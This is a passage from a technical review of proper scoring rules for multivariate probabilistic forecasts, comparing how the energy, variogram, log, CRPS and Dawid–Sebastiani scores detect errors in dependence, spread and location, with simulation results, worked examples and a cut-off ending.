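The third study takes its idea from household electricity demand. Someone showers every morning at 6, 7 or 8 o'clock, so demand has exactly one peak, but nobody knows in which hour. The model has three independent standard normal variables and adds 5 to one of them, chosen at random. Ziel and Berk compared this truth with seven wrong forecasts, using only 32 cases and 16,384 samples. Two of the forecasts are especially hard to tell from the truth:

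- One lets each hour have a peak with probability 1/3, independently of the others. Every hour has the right distribution, but about 30% of mornings have no peak and 4% have three.
- One is a normal distribution with the true mean and covariance matrix.

The CRPS of the separate hours cannot detect the first, and the Dawid–Sebastiani score cannot detect the second. The energy score detected all seven wrong forecasts, with average Diebold–Mariano statistics between about 4 and 14. Ziel and Berk prefer it mainly because it was the only established score that identified the true distribution in all three studies.

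The exact log score would also have done well here. Its expected loss is about 0.8 nats for the forecast with independent peaks and 1.1 nats for the normal forecast. The forecast with independent peaks gives any single-peak pattern a bit less than half its true probability, so its loss is nearly the same every morning and a handful of mornings would be enough to detect the error. The study shows that the energy score beats the Dawid–Sebastiani score on a distribution with several modes, but not that it beats the log score.

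### Scores designed to measure dependence

Before Ziel and Berk's reply, the usual response to Pinson and Tastu was to look for a more sensitive score. Scheuerer and Hamill (2015), in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, proposed the variogram score, which compares differences between pairs of variables:

VS(F, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|^p − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p)²

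The sums run over all pairs of variables, the weights wᵢⱼ are chosen in advance, and p is usually 0.5, 1 or 2. The difference between two variables with variance 1 and correlation ρ has variance 2(1 − ρ). If the true correlation is 0.8, this variance is 0.4, but a forecast of independence gives 2, which is five times too large, so the score changes a lot. If the true correlation is −0.8, the true variance is 3.6 and the forecast still gives 2, so the score changes less. Ziel and Berk observed this asymmetry in their simulations.

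Scheuerer and Hamill found the variogram score distinctly better than the energy score at detecting wrong correlations, both in simulations and for wind speed forecasts at five wind parks in Colorado. However, many wrong forecasts get the same expected variogram score as the true distribution, because the score depends only on the differences between variables. Adding the same constant to every variable leaves these differences unchanged. Replacing two independent normal variables with variance 1 by two with variance 2 and correlation 0.5 leaves the distribution of their difference unchanged. An evaluator who uses the variogram score therefore has to check the individual variables separately.

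Ziel and Berk use a copula energy score, which is the energy score of the variables' quantile levels, rescaled for the number of variables. They multiply its average by the average CRPS to get a single number that covers both the dependence and the individual variables. This does not work with copula scores that can be negative, such as the Dawid–Sebastiani score of the copula.

The outcomes' true quantile levels are unknown. If an evaluator computes them from the forecast's own distribution, a forecast with too much spread puts too many levels near 0.5, and a wrong forecast can then score better than the true distribution. Ziel and Berk replace each level with its rank among all the cases in the test set, which forces the levels to be evenly spread. The resulting score is therefore defined only for the test set as a whole.

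With a true correlation of −0.8 and a forecast of 0.3, the relative change was about 12% for the combined score and 5% for the energy score. But the combined score had lower Diebold–Mariano statistics than the energy score, which also outperformed the copula energy score used alone. This is the clearest evidence for Ziel and Berk's complaint about percentages, because the score with the larger percentage change had less power to detect the wrong correlation.

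The copula energy score did better on real data. Ziel and Berk forecast airline passenger numbers 12 months at a time, using a series from 1949 to 1960. Some of their models generate each path by drawing past errors independently, and others make successive errors move together as closely as possible. One such pair of models had CRPS values of 28.28 and 28.32, so their forecasts for single months were practically the same. Their energy scores were 121 and 197, with a Diebold–Mariano statistic of 27. The statistic for the copula energy score was 131. Both statistics are probably too high, because the study has only 19 forecast periods, which overlap, and the version of the test that Ziel and Berk describe ignores the resulting correlation between cases.

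The same data show the danger of relying on the variogram score alone. That score ranked a model with those artificially linked errors significantly ahead of the model with the best energy score, a result Ziel and Berk found hard to accept after looking at the simulated paths.

### Small ensembles

The case for the energy score weakens when the forecast consists of a few dozen samples. In *Investigations on the discrimination ability of multivariate scoring rules*, Stock (2022) reran Scheuerer and Hamill's simulations and added Diebold–Mariano tests. The true distribution has five normal variables with variance 1, and the correlation between variables i and j is exp(−|i − j|/3). Two wrong forecasts replace the 3 with 2, which makes the correlations too weak, or with 4.5, which makes them too strong. There are 5,000 cases, with 20 or 100 samples per forecast.

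With β = 1, most of the energy score's test statistics fell between −1.96 and 1.96, so the test usually could not distinguish the wrong forecasts from the truth. Results with 15 variables were similar. The variogram score detected both errors. The exact log score would have had a statistic of about 18 for the weak correlations and 17 for the strong ones.

This conflicts with Ziel and Berk's results, and the size of the ensemble probably explains most of it. A score estimated from samples contains sampling noise, which doesn't cancel in the difference between the two forecasts' scores because it differs between them. In the earlier example with independent variables and a forecast correlation of 0.4, the energy score needs about 110 cases if computed exactly. The table also includes the noise from using a finite ensemble for each forecast.

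| Score | Cases needed for a statistic of 2 |
|---|---|
| Log score, exact density | 100 |
| Energy score, exact | 110 |
| Energy score, 100 samples | 1,700 |
| Energy score, 20 samples | 8,500 |

With 100 samples, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.096, nearly four times the natural variation of the score difference between cases. Ziel and Berk's 16,384 samples reduce it to less than 0.01. They noticed the effect in the study of the shower peak, where the energy score's test statistic took about 1,000 samples to settle in some comparisons and perhaps more than 16,384 in the hardest ones. The variogram score worked relatively well with as few as 16 samples.

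The Dawid–Sebastiani score is also unreliable with 20 samples, and its failure is worse because it gave its best score to the forecast whose correlations were too weak. Most of the test statistics were below −1.96. Stock counts these as correct rejections because the test found a difference, but the negative sign means that the wrong forecast scored better. A forecast whose variances were 1.5 times too large also scored better, with every statistic below −4.75. This follows from the bias of a Gaussian fitted to a small ensemble. With 20 samples of five variables, the expected score is best when the forecast variances are 19/13 = 1.46 times the true ones, which is close to 1.5.

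Stock recommends a smaller exponent β for the energy score. With β = 0.1 and 100 samples, the test usually detected the wrong correlations, including those in two forecasts with the wrong pattern of correlations across 15 variables. A smaller β gives less weight to large distances, which contribute much of the sampling noise. In the two-variable example with 100 samples, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 cuts the number of cases needed from about 1,700 to about 1,000. With exact scores, lowering β makes almost no difference.

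A small β also works better when dependence is strong. Stock generalised Pinson and Tastu's bound to any β and found that, for two variables, the relative loss from ignoring perfect dependence peaks at 7.99% for β ≈ 0.72. The Diebold–Mariano statistic for the same pair of forecasts keeps rising as β falls towards 0, so choosing β to maximise the relative loss would give a less powerful score.

A smaller β did not help the energy score detect a forecast with the right correlation but the wrong kind of dependence. In Stock's test, the true distribution had a Gumbel copula, which makes two variables especially likely to be very high together, and the forecast had a Gaussian copula with approximately the same correlation, 0.7. With 100 samples, the energy score did not distinguish the two for any β tried, while the variogram score with p = 0.5 did. The difference matters to a grid operator worried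 about joint extremes.

### Realistic forecasting models

Simulations with normal variables and one isolated error are far from what most evaluators face. Alexander and colleagues used eight models of the kind financial forecasters use, fitted to daily data on eight exchange rates, eight interest rates or eight commodity prices. For each quarter, they took each model in turn as the truth, drew 5,000 outcomes from it and scored all eight models on them.

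They report an error rate, which is the share of single outcomes on which a wrong model scored better than the true one. When the truth was a model with changing volatilities and correlations, the error rates were:

| Score | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Variogram score, p = 0.5 | 31–32% |
| Variogram score, p = 1, and energy score | 39–42% |
| Variogram score, p = 2 | 50–54% |

Alexander and colleagues also computed the average ratio of each model's score to the true model's score, an extension of Pinson and Tastu's percentage. It was 1.23 for the energy score and 2.79, 5.30 and 78.13 for the variogram scores with p = 0.5, 1 and 2. The variogram score with p = 2 had the highest ratio but preferred the wrong model about half the time. They conclude that a high ratio is useless without a low error rate, which supports Ziel and Berk's criticism of percentages.

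They nevertheless favour the variogram score with p = 0.5, whereas Ziel and Berk favour the energy score. The disagreement arises partly because the two studies tested different kinds of error. Ziel and Berk deliberately included among their errors a common shift in all the variables, which the variogram score misses. Such a shift hardly arises in the daily financial returns used in the other study, because their means are close to zero.

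The financial study also provides little evidence about dependence. Six of the eight models use a Gaussian copula, and the models differ mainly in the distributions of the individual variables and the length of data used to fit them. A low error rate may therefore reflect sensitivity to volatility more than to correlation. The error rate also ignores the size of the differences, so a score that is often wrong, but only by small amounts, can still rank the models correctly on average. With all 5,000 outcomes the energy score ranked the true model first, but with samples of 100 it sometimes gave a wrong model a better score.

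## What changes as the number of variables grows

With more variables, the log score usually needs fewer test cases to reveal a wrong dependence structure. The energy score can match this if the evaluator computes it exactly, but estimating it accurately enough can take an enormous number of samples.

### A worked example

Suppose the truth is d normal variables with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ = 0.5 between every pair. The forecast has the right distribution for each variable but treats them as independent. Its expected log score is worse than the truth's by

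−½[(d − 1) ln(1 − ρ) + ln(1 + (d − 1)ρ)]

nats, where the expression in brackets is the logarithm of the determinant of the true correlation matrix. The score difference varies from case to case with standard deviation ρ√(d(d − 1)/2). The last column of the table gives the number of cases at which the average difference reaches two standard errors.

| d | Mean difference, nats | Standard deviation | Cases needed |
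|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 48 |
| 10 | 2.27 | 3.35 | 9 |
| 100 | 32.3 | 35.2 | 5 |

The last column levels off just above 4 because all the variables share one common component and each case provides only one draw of it. The count is conservative for large d because the differences are strongly skewed in favour of the true distribution. The true distribution gets the better log score on 72% of single outcomes with two variables and on more than 99% with 100.

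The forecast's expected energy score is 0.9% worse than the truth's with two variables and 1.9% worse with 100, and the loss never exceeds 2%. As with the 15% bound for perfect dependence, the small percentage understates how easily the score detects the error. With 100 variables, an exact energy score needs only about 7 cases to detect it, and one estimated from 100 samples per forecast needs about 30. The energy score can therefore easily detect one strong correlation shared by all the variables, but it has difficulty when the dependence is weak or confined to small groups.

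### Distances concentrate

The squared distance between two independent draws from a d-dimensional standard normal distribution is a sum of d terms that each average 2. For large d, the distance is therefore close to √(2d), with a standard deviation of about 1. Typical distances are 14 ± 1 with 100 variables and 141 ± 1 with 10,000.

When distances vary so little in relative terms, a mean distance is almost the same as the square root of the mean squared distance. The mean squared distance between independent draws from two distributions depends only on their means and total variances. Let V_F and V_G be the sums of the d variances under the forecast and the truth, and let μ_F and μ_G be the mean vectors. To leading order, the energy score's divergence is

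√(V_F + V_G + ‖μ_F − μ_G‖²) − ½√(2V_F) − ½√(2V_G)

This is zero if the means and the total variances agree, even if the correlations differ. An error in the means enters the expression directly, but an error in the total variance matters only because the square root is curved. This fits Li's result, as reported in *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), that a test based on energy distance is more powerful against differences in location than in scale.

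Correlations enter through the next term, which depends on how much the distances vary. For normal variables with unit variance and the right means, that term is approximately

√2 · S / (16 d^(3/2))

where S is the sum of the squared differences between all entries of the two correlation matrices. As a share of the perfect forecast's score, the loss is S/(8d²).

Suppose 100 variables form 50 separate pairs, with correlation 0.5 within each pair and none between pairs. A forecast that treats all the variables as independent has S = 25, and its energy score is only 0.03% worse than the true distribution's. Its log score is worse by 7.2 nats on average, so one or two cases are usually enough to detect the error.

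### Theorems about energy distance in high dimension

Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, prove that the energy distance converges to the leading-order expression as d grows. They conclude that when d is large the energy distance detects only differences in the means and in the total variance. They check the approximation on two normal distributions, one with twice the variance of the other. For 20 to 100 variables, the energy distance is between 0.98 and 1.00 times the leading-order expression.

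The proof requires each variable's contribution to the squared distance to stay within fixed bounds, and the relative variation of the squared distance to shrink quickly enough. The second condition holds if most variables are nearly independent, as in the example with pairs. It fails in the example with a common correlation of 0.5, where the squared distance between two outcomes has a standard deviation of about 70% of its mean, however many variables there are. The theorem therefore doesn't apply there, which explains why the energy score still works well.

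Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, study how a growing number of variables, d, affects a test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. The test sets its critical value by reshuffling the pooled data. They show that the energy-distance version rejects no more often than its false-alarm rate, even though the distributions differ, if the means and total variances nearly match, the dependence between variables is weak, and both samples grow, but much more slowly than d. If the sample sizes stay fixed as d grows, the test may keep some power, but it loses that too when the squared differences between the covariances add up to much less than d.

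In simulations with 500 variables and samples of 70 and 30, the energy-distance test detected small shifts in the means about as well as a rival method. It had very little power to detect a 5% difference in some of the standard deviations, which two rival tests detected easily.

These theorems concern two-sample tests, but a forecaster usually has only one outcome per forecast. The limit of the energy distance applies directly to the energy score, because the energy distance is that score's divergence. The power results apply less directly, because the number of samples per forecast and the number of cases play different roles in forecast evaluation.

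### The cost of using samples

A small divergence does not make forecast errors harder to detect if the score difference varies proportionally less from case to case. When the correlation errors are small and the variables are many and weakly dependent, the varying part of the score difference is nearly proportional, under both scores, to the sum of (rᵢⱼ − fᵢⱼ)yᵢyⱼ over all pairs of variables, where rᵢⱼ is the true correlation, fᵢⱼ the forecast correlation and yᵢ the observed value of variable i. An energy score computed exactly would therefore need about as many cases as the log score to detect these errors.

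Estimating the energy scores from m samples of each forecast adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1/√m to the difference between the two scores. This noise doesn't shrink as the number of variables d grows, but the expected loss from the misspecified forecast does. In the example with 50 pairs, the expected loss is 0.0022 and the noise is about 0.11 with 100 samples per forecast, so an evaluator would need about 9,500 cases to detect the error. With 10,000 samples per forecast, the evaluator would still need about 95 cases.

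Suppose the error shrinks as d grows, so that detecting it at two standard errors with the log score always takes about 19 cases. The table gives the number of samples at which the noise from sampling equals the natural variation between cases.

| Error in a forecast of d normal variables | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| All means slightly wrong | 2.4 d |
| All variances slightly wrong | 39 d |
| Missing correlation within separate pairs | 9.7 d³ |

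For the correlation error, the number of samples needed grows eightfold when the number of variables doubles. It is about 40,000 with 16 variables and nearly 10 million with 100.

### A benchmark with 19 kinds of error

Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, measured how often common scores detect a wrong forecast on a realistic test set. For each score they simulated 1,000 outcomes, drew m samples from the true distribution and m from the wrong one, and recorded the difference between the two scores. If this difference has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average over n cases is roughly normal. A one-sided test at the 5% level then has power

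Φ(√n · μ/σ − 1.645)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The power is the probability of detecting the error. A score that carries no information about the error has a power of 0.05.

They tested 19 types of error with 16 to 4,096 variables and n = 30 cases. Eleven types affect the distributions of individual variables, six affect correlations, and two confuse distributions that have one peak with distributions that have two. For each type and number of variables, they set the size of the error so that the exact log score had a power of 0.8. The errors therefore shrink as the number of variables grows. A shift in every mean is 0.23 standard deviations with 16 variables and 0.014 with 4,096. A common correlation that the forecast misses is 0.21 with 16 variables and 0.0012 with 4,096.

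The table gives the best power over all values of m, averaged over d. Two numbers appear where the benchmark has two versions of the error, such as a missing correlation and a spurious one. The CRPS column averages the score over the separate variables.

| Error | Energy score | CRPS | Variogram score | Dawid–Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of one normal variable | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
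| Mean of every normal variable | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Spread of one normal variable | 0.11, 0.28 | 0.40, 0.67 | 0.70, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.53 |
| Spread of every normal variable | 0.61, 0.62 | 0.45, 0.52 | 0.78, 0.80 | 0.31, 0.64 |
| Mean of one exponential variable | 0.75, 0.63 | 0.69, 0.71 | 0.34, 0.47 | 0.29, 0.43 |
| Mean of every exponential variable | 0.78, 0.78 | 0.74, 0.70 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.35, 0.81 |
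| Skewness of every variable | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Same correlation between all variables | 0.25, 0.18 | 0.08, 0.08 | 0.24, 0.11 | 0.51, 0.29 |
| Correlations of alternating sign | 0.27, 0.18 | 0.08, 0.09 | 0.28, 0.32 | 0.52, 0.31 |
| Correlation within separate pairs | 0.11, 0.12 | 0.08, 0.08 | 0.21, 0.22 | 0.38, 0.42 |
| One peak or two | 0.10, 0.13 | 0.09, 0.09 | 0.08, 0.09 | 0.07, 0.08 |

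The energy score is nearly as good as the log score at detecting wrong means, moderately good at detecting a wrong spread in every variable, and poor at detecting wrong correlations. Sampling noise explains most of this pattern. With 16,384 samples per forecast, the requirements in the previous table imply an average power of about 0.76 for wrong means (0.83 measured), 0.55 for wrong variances (about 0.61 measured) and 0.10 for missing correlations within pairs (0.11 measured).

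Marcotte and colleagues found the same dependence on m when the forecast means were wrong. When m was smaller than d, the power of the CRPS and the energy score dropped below 20%, and both would have needed about 300 cases instead of 30. The Dawid–Sebastiani score was best at detecting wrong correlations, but it requires m > d, and all the correlation errors involved normal distributions, which suit it.

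They conclude that none of the other scores is a good substitute for the log score in small test sets. That conclusion depends on computing the log score from the exact densities of both distributions, which the benchmark supplies. An evaluator who has only samples would instead compare the scores in the table's columns, and which of these is best depends on the type of error.

The tuning also restricts the benchmark to errors close to the limit of what the log score can detect. In a separate experiment with 16 variables and 4,096 samples, Marcotte and colleagues increased the missing correlation in steps. Every score that uses the joint distribution reached full power, but the energy score did so at a larger missing correlation than the variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores.

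Marcotte and colleagues' survey of machine learning papers suggests that evaluations are often far too small. One common test set has 7 cases of 8,880 electricity values each, another has 5 cases of 60,000 Wikipedia values each, and papers draw between 100 and 1,000 samples per forecast. At those sizes, a small error in every mean is hard to detect with the energy score. The electricity data cover 5,790 time points, so many more cases are available. They recommend increasing both the number of cases and the number of samples per forecast.

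### A test with solar power data

The true distribution of real data is unknown, so Marcotte and colleagues fitted a neural forecasting model, TACTiS, to solar power data and treated its distribution as the true one. Each forecast covered 72 ten-minute steps at 137 plants, or 9,864 variables, and they used m = 100 and n = 30.

They then made three wrong forecasts. The first has the right distribution for each variable but no correlations, the second multiplies every value by 1.05, and the third adds 0.05 to every value (the average value is 3.04). These errors reduce profit by 2.3%, 3.0% and 5.1%, respectively, for an operator who chooses which plants to run and commits to sales a day ahead.

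The exact log score detected all three errors with a power of essentially 1. The energy score detected the broken correlations with a power of 1.0, which surprised Marcotte and colleagues because m was much smaller than d. It mostly missed the added constant, the error that cost the operator most, and they attribute this to the large number of variables. The CRPS detected the constant with a power of 1.0 but the broken correlations with a power of only 0.05.

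The paper repeats the exercise with air pollution and electricity data. The table gives the energy score's power. For solar data, the paper's main text and appendix disagree, so the table shows both values.

| Data | d | Broken correlations | Values × 1.05 | Constant added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 9,864 | 1.0 | 0.75 or 0.30 | 0.19 or 0.10 |
| Air pollution | 12,960 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
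| Electricity | 8,880 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Solar plants in one region share the same sun and clouds, so their outputs probably resemble the example with one strong common correlation more than the example with separate pairs. That would explain why the energy score did so well there, and it may not do as well elsewhere. All the powers except the log score's are somewhat too high, because the experiment reused the same 100 samples for every forecast, which left out part of the sampling noise.

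### Scoring small groups of variables

If the evaluator knows which variables belong together, scoring them in small groups avoids much of the problem. In the example with 50 pairs, an evaluator can compute a two-variable energy score for each pair and add up the 50 scores. With 100 samples per forecast, detecting the missing correlations then takes about 13 cases instead of 9,500. The summed score does not measure dependence between pairs, so it is proper but not strictly proper.

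*Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) develops this approach in general, including scores that add up over patches of a map.

Chakraborty and Zhang keep a single distance, but they divide the variables into small groups, compute the Euclidean distance within each group, and take the square root of the sum of these distances. The resulting energy distance is still zero only if the two distributions are identical. In high dimension, its leading term compares the joint distribution of each group instead of just the means and total variance. If every group contains one variable, the leading term compares the distribution of each variable separately and misses correlations. Chakraborty and Zhang leave open how to choose the groups.

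A forecaster can report several scores. *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning* (2025) uses the energy, Dawid–Sebastiani and variogram scores together because each is insensitive to some errors.

### Covariances estimated from too little data

The log score's sensitivity is a drawback when a forecaster estimates many correlations from few data. In the earlier example of 100 variables with a common correlation of 0.5, a forecaster might know the means and that the distribution is normal, but estimate the covariance matrix from past cases. The table compares this forecast with the one that assumes independence.

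| Forecast | Expected log score loss, nats | Expected energy score loss |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 32.3 | 1.9% |
| Covariance from 110 past cases | 520 | 0.1% |
| Covariance from 1,000 past cases | 3.0 | 0.01% |

With 110 past cases, the two scores rank the first two forecasts in opposite orders. The forecast that uses the estimated covariance gets a better log score than the one that assumes independence only with more than about 200 past cases. With fewer than 100, the estimated covariance matrix is singular, and only the energy score can be computed for that forecast.

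The large logarithmic loss comes from a few weighted sums of the variables. With 100 variables and only 110 past cases, some weighted sums will by chance have hardly varied, and the fitted forecast can give them a variance hundreds of times too small. If the variance is 400 times too small, the next outcome typically lies about 20 forecast standard deviations from the mean, which alone adds about 200 nats to the loss. The error is small as a distance, because the true standard deviation of such a sum is only about 0.7, while typical distances between outcomes are around 13.

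Which ranking is more useful depends on the decision. Suppose the variables are the demands in 100 districts and the user needs the total, whose true standard deviation is 71. The forecast that assumes independence gives 10, while the estimated covariance usually gives a value within about 7% of the true one, so the energy score's ranking is useful here. The log score's ranking is more useful to a trader who looks for combinations of 100 assets with almost no risk, because the trader would select the combinations whose variance the estimated covariance understates.

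A forecaster can avoid most of the loss by regularizing the estimated matrix. With 110 past cases, using 90% of the estimated matrix plus 10% of the identity matrix cuts the expected log score loss from about 520 to about 26 nats, which is better than assuming independence. A bad log score in high dimension may therefore reflect missing regularization more than a poor model of the dependence.

*Online Multivariate Regularized Distributional Regression for High-dimensional Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (Hirsch, 2025) builds such a step into the fitting. The model forecasts Germany's 24 hourly day-ahead prices jointly. Their covariance matrix has 300 separate entries, each of which can depend on explanatory variables. The algorithm first treats the hours as independent, then adds dependence between neighbouring hours, then between hours further apart, and stops when the likelihood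 no longer improves enough. Over a test period from the end of 2018 to 2023, the forecasts were competitive on the log, variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores but had mixed results on other measures.

An evaluator can also detect overconfidence without a rival forecast. *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions* (Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle, 2022) compares the score a forecast receives with the score it should receive if outcomes came from that forecast. For a normal forecast of 100 variables, the squared distance of the outcome from the mean, relative to the forecast covariance, should average 100. When the covariance is estimated from 110 past cases, this distance averages about 1,200.

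Comparing averages does not reveal the error in the forecast of independence, because the squared distance still averages 100, as it would if the forecast were correct. Knüppel and colleagues propose another test that can detect the error because it uses the whole distribution of the scores. The standard deviation of the squared distance would be 14 if the forecast were correct, but it is 72 when the true correlation is 0.5.

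## Comparing and fitting models that are all wrong

The log score and the energy score rank wrong forecasts by different divergences from the truth, so more test cases would not have settled their disagreement in the example with 100 variables. For the same reason, fitting a misspecified family with different scores generally gives different members of it.

### The nearest member of a wrong family

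Suppose the true speeds at the two wind farms are normal with standard deviation 2 m/s and correlation 0.9, but the forecaster's family treats them as independent normal variables with a common standard deviation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence then splits into one term for each site and a constant for the missing dependence. Each site's term is smallest when the forecast for that site matches its true distribution, so minimizing the log score gives a standard deviation of 2 m/s.

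Minimizing the energy score gives 1.81 m/s. The independent forecast puts samples at combinations that almost never occur, such as a calm at one site and a gale at the other. Shrinking the spread pulls those samples closer to the outcomes, and this gain outweighs the small loss from making each site's forecast too narrow. The effect grows with the number of variables. If many variables are always equal to each other, the independent forecast with the best energy score has about 71% of the true standard deviation.

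A forecaster who simplifies the dependence between sites and then fits the whole model with the energy score will get overconfident forecasts for single sites. Fitting each site's distribution separately with the CRPS avoids this.

### Too wide or too narrow

The scores also penalize errors in spread differently. Suppose the truth is a standard normal distribution, and two normal forecasts have the right mean but the wrong standard deviation. The table gives their expected losses.

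| Forecast standard deviation | Log score, nats | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.318 | 0.092 |
| ½ | 0.807 | 0.046 |

The log score ranks the wide forecast first, and the CRPS ranks the narrow one first. An outcome of 2 is four standard deviations from the narrow forecast's mean, and the log score's penalty grows with the square of the number of standard deviations.

The forecast with standard deviation 2 ties with one whose standard deviation is 0.62 under the log score, and with one whose standard deviation is 0.32 under the CRPS. The two scores therefore rank it differently against any forecast with a standard deviation between 0.32 and 0.62.

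The result for the CRPS also holds for every energy score, with any number of variables and any true distribution that has the required moment. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) prove this in two steps in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*. Let G be the distribution of the outcome Y, and let G_c be the distribution of cY for any c > 0. When c > 1, the forecast G_c is too wide by the factor c, and G_{1/c} is too narrow by the same factor.

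- The energy distance is symmetric, so D(G_c, G) = D(G, G_c).
- Dividing all the variables by c turns G into G_{1/c} and G_c into G. It also divides every distance by c, and so the energy distance by c^β. Hence D(G, G_c) = c^β D(G_{1/c}, G).

Together these give

D(G_c, G) = c^β D(G_{1/c}, G)

The penalty for overstating the spread by a factor c is therefore c^β times the penalty for understating it by the same factor. With c = 2 and β = 1, the ratio is 2, as in the table. A smaller β brings the ratio closer to 1.

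This asymmetry is separate from the bias of the standard ensemble estimate, which also favours narrow forecasts. The fair estimate removes that bias but not the asymmetry, which is a property of the exact score.

The result depends on treating doubling and halving as errors of equal size. If the forecasts instead have standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.5, each wrong by 0.5, the wide one does better under both scores. Its loss under the log score is 0.128 nats, compared with 0.807 for the narrow one, and its loss under the CRPS is 0.028, compared with 0.046. The asymmetry is also mild when errors are small. With a 10% error, the energy score penalizes the wide forecast only 10% more than the narrow one.

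### Exceptions for the log score

The symmetry argument fails for the log score because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric. Buchweitz and colleagues show that the log score penalizes overestimating the scale less than underestimating it for normal, Laplace, exponential, gamma and Weibull distributions, but more for the inverse gamma distribution. The inverse gamma is the distribution of 1/Y when Y has a gamma distribution.

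A change of variable explains the reversal. Replacing y with 1/y in both forecast and outcome leaves the log score's divergence unchanged. It also turns a gamma forecast with too large a scale into an inverse gamma forecast with too small a scale, so the smaller divergence comes from overestimating the scale for the gamma and from underestimating it for the inverse gamma. For an exponential truth, the divergence is 0.19 nats when the forecast has twice the true scale and 0.31 when it has half. For the reciprocal of that variable, the two values are swapped. For a Cauchy distribution, both are 0.12 nats.

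The rate of a Poisson distribution and the shape parameter of a Pareto distribution don't measure spread, and the log score penalizes overestimating either one more than underestimating it. If the true mean of a Poisson count is 10, the expected penalty relative to the true distribution is 3.07 nats for forecasting a mean of 20 and 1.93 nats for forecasting a mean of 5. A larger Pareto shape parameter means a lighter tail, so here too the log score penalizes a tail that is too light more than one that is too heavy.

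For errors in location, the energy score gives the same expected loss to equal upward and downward shifts of the forecast, whatever the shape of the distribution. The log score does so if the distribution is symmetric. For a standard Gumbel distribution, which has a long upper tail, shifting the forecast up by 1 raises the expected log loss by 0.72 nats, and shifting it down by 1 raises it by 0.37. The upward shift is worse because it leaves more outcomes in the forecast's thin lower tail.

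Buchweitz and colleagues prove that no threshold weight for the CRPS removes both asymmetries, except the useless weight that is zero everywhere. A weight of 1/y, for example, makes the penalties for scale errors equal but those for location errors unequal.

### Rankings of real forecasters

Buchweitz and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly predictions of deaths in each US state. They used forecasts one to four weeks ahead from April 2020 to March 2023, and converted the published quantiles into densities and distribution functions. They ranked the forecasters for each state, date and horizon, then averaged the ranks for ten leading forecasters.

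Of these forecasters, the four with the widest forecasts ranked two places higher on average under the log score than under the CRPS, and none ranked lower under the log score. The four with the narrowest forecasts ranked 1.75 places higher on average under the CRPS, and none ranked lower under it. For example, OliverWyman-Navigator, one of the wide forecasters, ranked fourth under the log score and eighth under the CRPS, while SteveMcConnell-CovidComplete, one of the narrow ones, ranked sixth and second. The Hub's own combination of forecasts ranked first under both scores.

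Forecasters are ranked within each case, so differences in scale between cases, such as some states having many more deaths, cannot explain the pattern. But the true distributions are unknown, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether the wide forecasts were too wide or the narrow ones too narrow. The same pattern appeared among the 50 best teams in the M5 Uncertainty Competition, in which almost 900 teams forecast quantiles of retail sales.

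Buchweitz and colleagues ran a more direct test with climate models. They compared monthly maximum summer temperatures from 30 models with observations for 1950 to 2014 at 3,055 grid points. At each point they estimated a density for each model and one for the observations, then shifted the model's density to the observed mean. Where a model's spread was too large by some factor, they also tried a spread too small by the same factor, and vice versa.

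For all 30 models, making the wide distributions too narrow lowered the average divergence of the CRPS, and making the narrow ones too wide lowered the average Kullback–Leibler divergence. The theorems assume that forecast and truth have the same shape, but these results indicate that the preference also holds when the shapes differ.

The choice of score is therefore likely to affect how a wide forecaster ranks against a narrow one, but an evaluator can check calibration directly. A forecaster whose 50% intervals contain 70% of outcomes is too wide, however the scores rank it.

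### Preparing for a change in spread

A forecaster who knows the past distribution exactly can still be wrong about the future. Suppose past outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, but the standard deviation in the test period will be 2 or ½ with equal probability. Among normal forecasts with mean 0, the best standard deviation is 1.46 under the log score and 1.15 under the CRPS.

Both scores reward a wider forecast than the past data suggest. The CRPS does so even though it penalizes narrow forecasts less, because here the forecast stays fixed and the truth changes. A standard normal forecast has a CRPS loss of 0.092 when the true standard deviation is 2 and 0.046 when it is ½, so the volatile case carries more weight.

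Buchweitz and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the logarithm of the future scale has a symmetric distribution around its past value. Under the log score, the forecaster should then inflate the scale for normal, Laplace, exponential, gamma and Weibull forecasts. Under the CRPS, whether to inflate or deflate the scale depends on the family, and the forecaster should inflate it for exponential forecasts.

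They call this hedging and present it as a limit on the claim that proper scores encourage honesty. That goes too far, because hedging doesn't contradict propriety. A forecaster who thinks standard deviations of 2 and ½ are equally likely believes in an equal mixture of two normal distributions, and as they note, reporting that mixture gives the best expected score under any proper score. Inflating the scale is the best substitute when the forecast has to be a single normal distribution.

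### A normal model for contaminated data

Suppose 95% of outcomes come from a standard normal distribution and 5% from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. These could be electricity price errors, with an occasional day of spikes. A forecaster fits a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, but no value of σ matches this mixture.

The expected log score of the normal forecast is a constant plus ln σ + E(Y²)/(2σ²), which is smallest when σ² = E(Y²). Here E(Y²) = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95, so the minimizing σ is 2.44, the true standard deviation.

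For the CRPS, the difference between a forecast draw and an outcome is normal with variance σ² + 1 or σ² + 100. Up to a constant factor, the expected score is

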